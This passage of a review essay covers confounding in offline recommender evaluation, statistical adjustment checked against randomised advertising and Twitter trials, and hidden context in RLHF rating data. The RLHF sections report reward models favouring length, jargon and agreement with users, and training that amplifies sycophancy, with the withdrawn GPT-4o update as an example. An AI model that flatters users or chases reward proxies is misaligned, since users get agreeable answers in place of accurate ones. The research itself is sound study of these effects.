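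Gao and colleagues did this with eight recommenders, four of which can ask users what they like, and tested them on simulated users built from different parts of the table. A method that simply recommended popular videos did well when the visible part consisted mostly of popular videos, but got worse as more of the table became visible. A test set collected by one recommender can therefore favour similar recommenders. In tests where each user liked several videos, the ranking of the eight methods changed even when the visible part was a random sample, because small samples contained too few of the videos each user liked. Filling in the hidden values with a statistical model helped only in some cases.

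Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used the table to check the usual way of comparing recommenders. They trained 45 models in 123 configurations, ranked them on held-out records from the ordinary data, and ranked them again on the nearly complete table. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. τ was negative in every comparison, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.5, three out of four pairs of models are in opposite order in the two rankings.

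On MovieLens, a set of film ratings for which 51 users had also said how much they wanted to see many other films, the agreement was weak but positive. For short lists of films that users were very interested in, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. The KuaiRec result therefore does not show that ordinary test data usually rank models backwards. Parajuli and colleagues suggest that KuaiRec may differ because they had to treat viewing time as a rating and could not separate earlier records from later ones.

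KuaiRec's construction may also have contributed. Its ordinary data leave out everything in the nearly complete table, so that researchers can train models on one and test them on the other. For a fifth of the users, the ordinary data therefore contain none of the table's 3,327 videos. A model that recommends one of these videos to such a user gets no credit in the ordinary test, even if the user watched the video twice.

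The KuaiRand dataset, from the same app, includes videos shown truly at random (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022, *KuaiRand*). For two weeks in 2022, Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The data include 12 kinds of response, such as likes and viewing time, and identify each user and video, so researchers can follow a person's behaviour before and after a random video. Kuaishou has not published the probability of a replacement, to protect its recommendation strategy, but every video in the pool had the same chance of being chosen.

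The experiment began with more than 200,000 users, but the data set keeps only those who saw at least ten random videos. Heavy users get more lists and therefore more random replacements, so the results represent them better than occasional users. The pool of random videos is also tiny compared with the 32 million videos in the ordinary data.

The videos shown at random in KuaiRand still appear in one choice context. In the app's most common layout, each video starts playing as soon as the user reaches it. The data can show which videos hold people's attention longer under this arrangement, but not how long people would watch if they had to tap to start each video.

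### Confounding that engineers create themselves

A recommender chooses items using information the platform has on file, so in principle its logs contain every confounder that influenced the choice. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue that routine engineering still reintroduces confounding, because models often omit information that an earlier or neighbouring model used.

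In the cookery video example, the logging policy used a feature that recorded who liked cooking, and it mostly showed the video to those people. Suppose engineers decide that this feature is not worth keeping, and train a new model without it on the same log. The feature is still in the database, but it is now an unobserved confounder for the new model, which estimates that 46% of people will click on the video. If another video gets clicks from 40% of everybody, the new model will show everyone the cookery video instead, and only 30% will click.

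Merkov and colleagues simulated such a sequence with ten possible recommendations and two features of the user, each with five values. The recommender started with random choices, then used one feature, then both, then one again. The first model with one feature worked well because it learned from random choices. When the recommender returned to one feature, using exactly the same method, the click rate fell because the model now learned from choices that had depended on both features. The click rate recovered a day later because each model trained only on the previous day's log, which by then came from a policy that used one feature.

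In an A/B test, where a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of its recommender, the fault can last much longer. Suppose version A uses one of two features, version B uses both, and the platform retrains both versions every day on their combined log. Version A keeps learning from B's choices, which depend on a feature that A lacks. In the simulation, A's click rate stayed lower for as long as the test ran. Engineers would overestimate the extra feature's value, even though users were assigned at random. Training each version only on its own users' data removed the problem but left each with less data.

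Separate teams can produce the same result without dropping anything. An advertiser may use one model to estimate the chance of a click and another to estimate the chance that a click leads to a sale, then multiply the two. Far fewer people buy than click, so the sales model's team has a good statistical reason to use fewer features. But the system's choices then depend on features that the sales model ignores. The same happens if one model decides whether to show a recommendation and another decides which one to show.

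There is little evidence of how common this is in practice. The simulations show that the mechanism works on invented users, and Merkov and colleagues believe that most companies neglect it, but they call this informed speculation, based partly on the lack of published accounts of anyone preventing it. The remedies are fairly simple. Engineers can add a new feature to every model at once and, after removing one, wait until the old data have left the training window. They can also record the probability with which the system made each choice. In the cookery example, those probabilities alone are enough to correct the 46% to 30%, even if nobody remembers that the policy used people's interest in cooking.

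## Whether statistical adjustment can replace a control group

Statistical adjustment has mostly given wrong answers, some of them very wrong, when researchers have checked it against randomised trials, although it did well in one large test on Facebook. Analysts who use it compare people in different conditions who are alike in every recorded way. Platforms may prefer this to running experiments, which take time and can lose clicks, because they already record thousands of facts about each user. Researchers have tested it by analysing the same randomised trial twice, once with its control group and once as if it had none.

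### How adjustment works

Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 heavy viewers and 1,000 light ones. Heavy viewers watch 100 minutes a day with autoplay on and 80 with it off, and light viewers watch 50 and 30. Autoplay therefore adds 20 minutes in both groups. If 800 heavy viewers and 400 light viewers leave it on, people with autoplay watch 83 minutes on average and people without it watch 42.5. About half of this 41-minute difference arises because heavy viewers are more likely to leave autoplay on. Comparing heavy viewers only with heavy viewers, and light with light, gives the correct 20 minutes.

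Matching compares people who have autoplay with people who don't but have the same features. With thousands of features, hardly anyone has an exact match, so analysts usually match people on their propensity, which here is the estimated probability that someone with those features has autoplay. In regression, the analyst instead fits a model of how features relate to viewing among people without autoplay, uses it to predict how much people with autoplay would have watched without it, and subtracts that prediction from how much they did watch.

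Double machine learning combines the two ideas. A model tuned for accurate prediction tends to shrink weak influences towards zero, which can distort the effect the analyst wants to measure. The method therefore trains one model to predict each person's condition and another to predict the outcome. It then checks whether people who were in the condition more often than predicted also watched more than predicted. Each model makes predictions only for people who were not in its training data, so that chance patterns it has memorised can't make its predictions look more accurate than they are.

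All these methods assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded features, the condition a person is in is unrelated to what she would do in either condition. Suppose the heavy viewers who switched autoplay off were trying to cut down, and would have watched 80 minutes even with it on. Autoplay then has no effect on them, but matching still gives an estimated effect of 20 minutes, because the log does not record that they were trying to cut down. Like weighting, these methods also fail if some kinds of people are never in one of the conditions.

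Researchers cannot confirm unconfoundedness from logs, because the assumption concerns what people would have done in a condition they were not in. They can check whether the adjusted estimate is right by comparing it with the result of a trial of the same treatment.

### Fifteen advertising campaigns

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 trials that advertisers ran on Facebook in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, who could not. Whenever a control user would have seen one of those ads, Facebook instead showed the runner-up ad in the auction for that slot.

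In one typical retailer's campaign, 0.045% of the test group bought something online, against 0.033% of the control group. Only 37% of the test group saw an ad, so the difference of 0.012 percentage points must come from that 37%. Dividing 0.012 by 0.37 gives an increase of about 0.033 percentage points among the people who saw an ad. Since 0.079% of them bought something, about 0.046% would have done so anyway. The ads therefore raised purchases among them by 73%, which advertisers call the lift.

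Gordon and colleagues then discarded the control group and compared users in the test group who saw the ads with those who did not. These groups differ for several reasons. People who spend more time online see more ads and also buy more online. Facebook aims ads at people it expects to respond, and competing advertisers bid more for some users than for others.

The raw comparison gives a lift of 216%, calculated from the purchase rates in the manuscript. (The manuscript reports 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates, not the increase, and its raw figures for the other campaigns have the same error.) Adjusting for all the available variables, including age, number of friends, neighbourhood data, Facebook activity and a composite score that Facebook calculates, produced estimates from 37% to 100%, depending on the method, and one of these, 74%, was almost exactly right.

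For another campaign, the trial found a lift of 2.4%, but the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. A third campaign had the same true lift, but adjustment with the full set of features made the ads appear to reduce purchases by 12% to 14%. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. No method was reliably better than the others.

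Without the trial, an analyst could not have told which estimates were accurate. The usual check is whether the two groups have similar average features after matching, but it covers only recorded features. The groups met this standard in every campaign, including the one with the estimate of 1,306%.

### Better models and 663 trials

Fifteen campaigns may have been too few, or the methods too simple. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the test in *Close Enough?* (2022), using 663 Facebook trials from late 2019 and early 2020. They had more than 5,000 features per user, including interests, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own estimates of how likely each person was to respond. They used deep learning to estimate propensity scores and outcomes, and compared propensity score matching with double machine learning.

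Many trials tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in all. The table shows the median lift estimated by each method, and how far the double machine learning estimate typically was from the trial estimate for the same campaign.

| Outcome | Trial | Matching | Double machine learning | Median error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
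| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

Estimates from double machine learning differed from the trial results by more than chance would explain in 75% of comparisons, and those from matching did so in 89%. Double machine learning came closer to the trial results than the raw comparison in about four cases out of five, but it removed at least 80% of the error in only 20% to 42% of them, depending on the outcome. The median estimate for purchases was almost five times the ads' real effect.

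Gordon and colleagues consider this a fault of the data more than of the models. Whether a user sees an ad depends on whether the ad enters an auction at that moment and wins, and whether the user scrolls far enough. Facebook did not keep the details of each auction, and storing them for billions of auctions a day would be expensive. They cite a study by Tunuguntla in which statistical adjustment did match the trial result. He had the details of every bid because he had built his own system for bidding on ads.

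Advertising is also a hard test because the effects are small. If an ad raises purchases by 5%, a slight difference between the people who see it and those who don't can affect purchases more than the ad does. Autoplay had a much larger effect in the Netflix trial, and a modest confounder would distort an estimate of that size proportionally less.

### When people choose their own setting

In the advertising studies, Facebook's software mostly decided who saw which ads. Choice contexts, however, often vary because users change their settings. Comparing users who changed a setting with those who did not is ethically attractive because nobody is experimented on without their consent. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) tested how well this comparison works, using four trials at Twitter with millions of users each.

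The trials covered personalised phone notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline, and a filter that hides low-quality notifications. Control users never had the feature. Test users had it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% did. For the analysis without a control group, Milli and colleagues compared test users who kept the feature with those who switched it off, and tried matching, regression and propensity weighting.

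In the trials, all three kinds of personalisation increased the time people spent on Twitter, but every comparison without the control group indicated that they reduced it. For the filter, the outcome was how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them. The comparisons correctly showed a reduction but overstated it by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Weighting had again made the groups look alike on almost every recorded feature.

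Milli and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversed signs, and the data are compatible with both. People who leave the algorithmic timeline may be the minority who prefer a chronological one, and they spend more time on Twitter because they have the timeline they want. Or they may be enthusiasts who know where to find the settings and would use Twitter heavily with either timeline.

A defender of adjustment could object that the study used only 12 variables, such as account age and number of followers. It did not measure how active people were just before they dropped the feature, because users have the feature from the start and can drop it at any time, so those who keep it have no comparable date to measure from. Adjusting for more variables might well have helped.

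Milli and colleagues reply that adjustment faces a "Catch-22." Adjustment works only if the analyst has recorded everything that influences both the setting a person chooses and the outcome. To know that nothing is missing, the analyst needs a good model of why people choose as they do. But a major reason for giving users a choice is that nobody has such a model. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a formal contradiction.

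Statistical adjustment is even harder when the goal is to learn what people want. Preference is then one of the confounders, because it affects both the setting and the behaviour. The analyst would have to adjust for the very thing she is trying to measure, which requires a good record of it, and with that record she would have little need for the comparison.

### The test that adjustment passed

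Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, had a better result. They asked how much more likely people are to share a link on Facebook if they see that a friend has shared it. Friends have similar tastes, so many would have shared the same links anyway. An experiment provided a control group by randomly withholding some stories about friends' sharing from the News Feed. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced this group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend share the link, 677 million observations in all.

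Without adjustment, the comparison overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographics and other commonly used features hardly helped. Adjusting for a single measure of closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the bias. A model that adjusted for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, and its estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the trial's.

So adjustment can work, and having relevant features matters more than having many. Someone's history of sharing similar links almost directly records the taste that confounds the comparison. Purchases from a particular advertiser are much rarer, so a user's history contains less information about them. Eckles and Bakshy caution against relying on the method for rare or new behaviours. For example, a platform that has just introduced autoplay has no history of how each viewer responds to it.

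They also needed the trial to find out that 3,700 features were enough, and that demographics were not.

### Looking for what the log leaves out

When no trial exists, analysts can test for some hidden confounding with a negative control, an outcome that the condition cannot have affected. For example, switching autoplay off in June cannot change what somebody watched in May. If viewers who switched it off in June had already watched less in May than the people matched with them, the matching has failed. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the matching worked, because a resolution made in June to watch less would not have affected viewing in May.

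Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Gordon and colleagues did this for the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, by simulating an extra feature that would make the adjusted estimate match the trial result. For the retailer, a feature about as informative as the neighbourhood data would have been enough. For the campaign with the 1,306% estimate, the feature would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the data they had. They conclude that even people inside the company would struggle to find data that good.

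Another version puts a limit on the missing confounder. Let p be the estimated probability that a person responds to an item, based on recorded features, and p* the true probability, which also depends on unrecorded ones. The analyst assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor Γ:

1/Γ ≤ [p*/(1 − p*)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ

If p is 0.2, weighting counts each response as 1/0.2 = 5 responses. The odds implied by p are 0.25, but with Γ = 2 the true odds can be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.5. This puts p* between 0.11 and 0.33, so the response should count as between 3 and 9 responses. The analyst can then report the range of results that these weights allow. That range is valid only if Γ is large enough, and the analyst cannot determine Γ from the log.

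Natural experiments deal with confounding through their design, so the analyst does not need a complete list of confounders. Milli and colleagues exempt them from the Catch-22 for this reason. For example, an advertiser's daily budget may run out at an hour that depends on other people's behaviour, so similar users see the ad at five o'clock but not at six. Or a company may change a default, as in the pension study, and an analyst can compare people who joined just before and just after the change. The analyst still has to argue that nothing else changed at the same time, and the result applies only to people near the cutoff.

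### Adding a small trial to a large log

A platform could run a short trial on some of its users and use the result to correct what it infers from years of records on all of them. Athey, Chetty and Imbens (2020) developed a method for this in *Combining Experimental and Observational Data to Estimate Treatment Effects* and applied it to school classes.

Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes, found that small classes raised third-grade test scores by 0.181. In New York's school records, pupils in small classes scored 0.087 lower in third grade and 0.183 lower in eighth. Athey and colleagues wanted to estimate small classes' effect on eighth-grade scores, which the experimental data did not include.

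In its simplest form, their method fills in each experimental pupil's missing eighth-grade score with the average score of New York pupils who had the same class size and third-grade score. Comparing small and regular classes within the experiment then gives an estimate of the effect on eighth-grade scores. Including the experiment changed the estimated effect of small classes in New York from negative to positive.

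The method has two demanding assumptions. Pupils in the experiment must be comparable to those in New York once the analyst has accounted for recorded differences. If they aren't, the gap between 0.181 and −0.087 might exist because small classes work differently in New York, rather than because schools place weaker pupils in them, and the analyst cannot tell which from the data. Athey and colleagues also assume that the same hidden factors distort the third-grade and eighth-grade comparisons. A streaming service that used a two-week trial of autoplay to correct its records of who cancels a year later would have to make a similar assumption. The assumption would fail if, for instance, people who are about to lose their jobs switch autoplay off but watch as much as ever until they cancel.

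Analysts can also use a trial only to check an adjusted estimate. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) reviews techniques that compare trial estimates with adjusted ones and automatically search for groups of people in whom they disagree. But agreement in one trial does not validate the next adjusted estimate. The retailer's campaign would have passed such a check, and an advertiser who then trusted adjustment in other campaigns could have believed the 1,306% figure.

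### Hidden confounding in recommenders

Recommender researchers have tried to correct for unrecorded confounders without any randomised training data. *PUID* (Li, 2026) builds on an earlier method that applies one value of Γ to every user and item and trains the recommender to do well under the worst weights that value allows. Li argues that hidden confounding varies between users and items, and calculates a separate Γ for each user-item pair from how much their recorded features reveal about which items the user responds to.

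The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this relationship. It describes hidden confounding as weak where recorded features predict responses well, but in its formula Γ increases as those features become more informative, which allows for more hidden confounding.

Li tested the method on the randomly chosen songs in Yahoo! R3. The score was the chance that a model ranks a song the user liked above one they disliked, so guessing would get 0.5. It was 0.587 without correction, 0.593 with ordinary weighting, 0.610 with a single Γ and 0.614 with individual values of Γ. Allowing for hidden confounding seems to have helped, but using individual values added little.

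Shuqiang Zhang, Yuchao Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, make the more specific assumption that the unrecorded influences on whether a person responds to an item, and those on how much she likes it, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. They use the shape of that distribution to estimate ρ from ordinary logs and correct for it.

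In a simulation with ρ at 0.6, Zhang and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 1.5, against 3.3 to 3.6 for four standard methods. But they drew the simulated influences from the same distribution that the method assumes. On the randomly chosen coats in the Coat data, their method scored 0.775 on a ranking measure like Li's, against 0.770 for the best earlier methods, a gap no larger than the margins of error. Zhang and colleagues say their results on real data confirm that such correlated influences exist. Better rankings are only indirect evidence, since a method can improve predictions for other reasons.

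Both methods train without randomised data, but testing whether they work still requires it, because held-out records from the ordinary log have the same confounding as the training data. Other methods also train on a small set of randomised ratings. Zhang and colleagues object that such data are very expensive, but a platform has to collect some anyway to check any of these corrections.

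## Unrecorded context in the human ratings that train language models

Chatbot developers decide which answers people rate and under what conditions, so they could run controlled experiments on ratings fairly easily. But they often collect ratings without a control condition and record little about the circumstances in which people gave them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater typically reads a prompt and two answers from a language model, then picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices and train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

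### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which exp(x) means e to the power of x:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

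The formula contains the two answers but not the rater or the situation. If half the raters love an answer and the other half hate it, the comparison looks the same as one in which every rater chose at random.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that public datasets usually contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice. The datasets don't reliably identify the rater and usually omit how long she had been working and what she had rated before. Suppose that 70% of raters choose a careful answer over a slick one when calm, but only 40% do so under stress. If half of the ratings come from stressed raters, 55% of all choices favour the careful answer, and its advantage in score falls from 0.85 to 0.20. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not restore that advantage. The paper proposes ways to test for such an effect but reports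 no measurements of it.

The order of the options can matter too. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which participants chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Raters also differ in how long they take. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, raters took about three minutes per comparison, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds.

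HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, combines ratings from people instructed to choose the more helpful answer with ratings from people instructed to choose the more harmless one. When Wu asked 50 people to pick the better answer in pairs from this dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The disagreement could come from differences in instructions, knowledge or taste, or from carelessness, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

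### Why the reward model works like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who choose it over each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

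When the scores fit the data as well as they can, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that wins more often on average must get the higher score.

For example, suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or long answer, and 60% of raters always prefer the shorter of two answers. The other 40% like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the short one. The table shows how often each answer wins.

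| | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the short answer to the medium one, but the medium answer has the higher average because it always beats the long one. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures gives scores of about 1.24 for short, 1.55 for medium and 0 for long. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of raters choose medium over short, but 60% choose short.

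The winner also depends on which answers the developer includes. The general formula in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) weights each rival by how often it appears in the comparisons. If short and medium answers are equally common, medium wins only when more than a fifth of the answers are long. A developer could therefore change the winner by generating more long answers, without any rater changing her mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar weakness of the Borda count, in which adding near-copies of an existing option can change the winner.

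The medium answer may still be a reasonable choice, because it is nobody's least favourite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those that win each direct comparison. A developer who wants the majority's choice would need another rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes one that would pick the short answer in this example, because that answer beats each of the others in a direct vote.

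Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that the reward model ranks two answers correctly if every rater prefers the same one in every context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the ranking generally matches the answers' average value to raters.

Comparisons between answers can be misleading when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for university applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A high-income applicant loses little by reading about the grant, while a poorer one may need it to afford university. The comparisons show which answer each person prefers, but not how strongly, so the reward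 model learns to favour answers that leave the grant out. Even with unlimited data, no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons.

### Estimating a spread of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, instead of a single score. In the simpler version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that A wins is

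P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A 50–50 split on one pair could mean that the answers are equally good or that they divide the raters. The model has to separate these by looking at other comparisons. An answer that divides people has a large σ, so its results stay closer to 50% even against much better or worse answers.

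The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF without telling the model which instruction each rater had received. They measured the share of variation in estimated scores that came from differences between the answers' mean scores, and attributed the rest to hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 for the two combined.

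The fall to 0.53 is good evidence that the method detects mixed instructions. But a single number is hard to interpret, because a second version of the method that divides the scores into categories gave 0.53 for the harmlessness ratings alone. A large spread also does not show whether raters had different instructions or had the same instructions but different values.

Developers can still use the spread to avoid risky answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the ratings scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that divide raters, reduced this to 13.4% in the version with categories. That version was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

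Later researchers have tried to model the missing context directly. *AllotNet* (2026), on moral judgements about humanitarian aid, learns several sets of priorities and uses recorded background information to weight them. It also lists reward models that combine several kinds of rater or infer the context as a hidden variable. But the first approach works only if someone recorded the background information, and inferring a rater's outlook from her other choices requires knowing which choices were hers.

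Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research on "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no stable opinion on a question. Non-attitudes are a greater concern for open-ended moral questions than for a choice between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

### How length, confidence and agreement stand in for quality

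A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one. People who know a subject often write more confidently about it, and a user who is right should get an answer that agrees with her. Because these features are confounded with quality in the ratings, a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length, confidence or agreement even if raters care only about quality. Raters may also like these features for their own sake, or judge by them to save time.

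Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how correlation between two features of an answer affects reward models. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and created artificial choices in which following instructions counted three times as much as truthfulness. They then trained reward models on subsets of the data in which the two features were more or less strongly correlated.

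| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new data with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on data with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The usual test on new data of the same kind hardly detects the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 column is the most realistic.

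Noise in the ratings can also increase the influence of length on a reward model's scores. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, at which point the labels contained no information about quality. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily overlook.

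Whether longer answers score higher or lower depends on the task. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models scored longer answers to mathematical problems markedly lower. A fixed length penalty could therefore make such a model worse.

A small bias towards agreement can grow when developers train a chatbot on the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, which multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour. Suppose a user is mistaken, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with her in 60% of otherwise equal comparisons. The agreeing answer then scores log 1.5 higher than the other, so training multiplies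 the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. If 30% of the chatbot's answers agreed with the mistake before training, 39% do so afterwards with β = 1, and 76% with β = 5.

In real data, agreeing answers also vary in quality, so the result depends on which answers score highest. Shapira and colleagues found a reward gap in favour of agreement on a substantial share of prompts. The mechanism could have contributed to the excessive flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

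### Randomising the conditions of rating

The simplest experiment is to show each pair of answers in both orders, to different raters chosen at random. Suppose that 65% choose answer A when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. A developer who always put A first would record 65%, while the average over both orders is 55%. Goldin and Reck's formula also applies, since order is a frame. If no rater favours an answer because it comes second, 45% would choose A in either order and 35% would choose B in either order. Of these consistent raters, who make up 80% of the total, 56% prefer A.

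Automated evaluators need the same check. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that scored pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The researchers trained it with the answers in random order but tested it with the better answer always first. When they swapped the answers, its accuracy fell to 19.2%. They then scored each pair in both orders to separate the effect of content from the effect of order. The effect of order was on average 1.5 times as large as the effect of content. Randomizing the order during training had balanced the position effect across the data but had not removed it from individual scores.

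The effect of order can change between tasks. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used a language model to compare political statements in both orders. In one study the model chose the second statement slightly more often, and in another it chose the first and second almost equally often. Swapping the order still changed about 9% of its choices in both studies. A correction measured on one set of questions may therefore not suit another.

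Developers can randomise instructions in the same way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare clips of a vehicle collecting coins and driving to a goal. They tried showing raters extra calculations, training them to judge the clips by a particular standard, and changing only the question. Each change significantly affected people's choices in at least some settings, although the game's rewards stayed the same. People might react differently to chatbot answers, but the result shows that the wording of a rating task can affect what a reward model learns.

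In *LLMAdBench* (2026), raters compared pairs of chatbot answers containing advertisements, with or without a label disclosing the ads. Both conditions used the same pairs, so any systematic difference in choices came from the label. Random halves of the ratings within each condition agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 without the label and 0.975 with it. This agreement cannot show whether the label affects choices, because both halves come from the same condition.

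To study time limits, a developer could repeat Agan and colleagues' film experiment with chatbot answers, giving some raters one minute and others ten. If the reward model trained on the hurried group's ratings favoured long or confident answers more than the other group's model did, time pressure would be the likely reason. The developer would still have to decide which group's ratings to use.

### Prompts that raters did not write

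Many ratings come from people who judge answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the rater's background can then affect both the prompt and the choice. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings might learn to score technical answers higher whenever a question is specialised, even when a worried patient is asking.

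To measure this effect, they used a version of HH-RLHF with artificial labels, so that every pair of responses had one choice based on helpfulness and another on harmlessness. They then varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. The two always match in the original data, because the raters judging harmlessness dealt with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the reward models on the combinations missing from the original data, such as helpfulness ratings for provocative prompts. When aim and prompt had always matched in training, accuracy was just below 55% for all three designs, even though each model received the rater's aim as an input. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched pairs. One design discouraged the model from using the type of prompt. This helped most when there were few mismatched pairs.

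One recommendation is to assign prompts to raters at random. This breaks the link between a rater's background and the question, but it can also remove useful knowledge. A patient knows what she meant by her question, and a doctor may notice an error that a random rater would miss. A developer could have both the prompt's author and a randomly chosen person rate the same answers, record which ratings came from the author, and compare the two sets to see where they differ.

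When prompts have to come from the raters themselves, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, but an explanation written after a choice is not a reliable record of the reason for it. In Wu's experiment, after participants had chosen an answer, he sometimes showed them the other one, told them it was their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, though the swaps were harder to notice because participants could no longer see both answers. Some of their explanations referred to details found only in the answer they had rejected.

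### Pairs that differ in one feature

Researchers can also test a finished reward model on pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for agreement with the user by adding the user's suggested answer to a question. It measures how often a reward model that had scored the right answer higher switches to the user's wrong suggestion. On multiple-choice maths problems, this happened in 25% to 87% of cases, depending on the model.

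Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it. Three people then judged each pair, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with the majority's.

A model's strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a fault, because people may share it. The models favoured answers with lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists too, so reward models' choices seldom differed from theirs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. Across all five features, models and people chose differently in 39.4% of pairs. Some of this difference is probably noise in the human ratings, since raters in *HREF* agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

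The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer contained a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. We cannot tell from these data whether raters liked the jargon or whether the answers containing it were better for other reasons. In the controlled pairs, people liked jargon less than the training data suggested, which supports the second explanation.

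### When a rewrite changes more than intended

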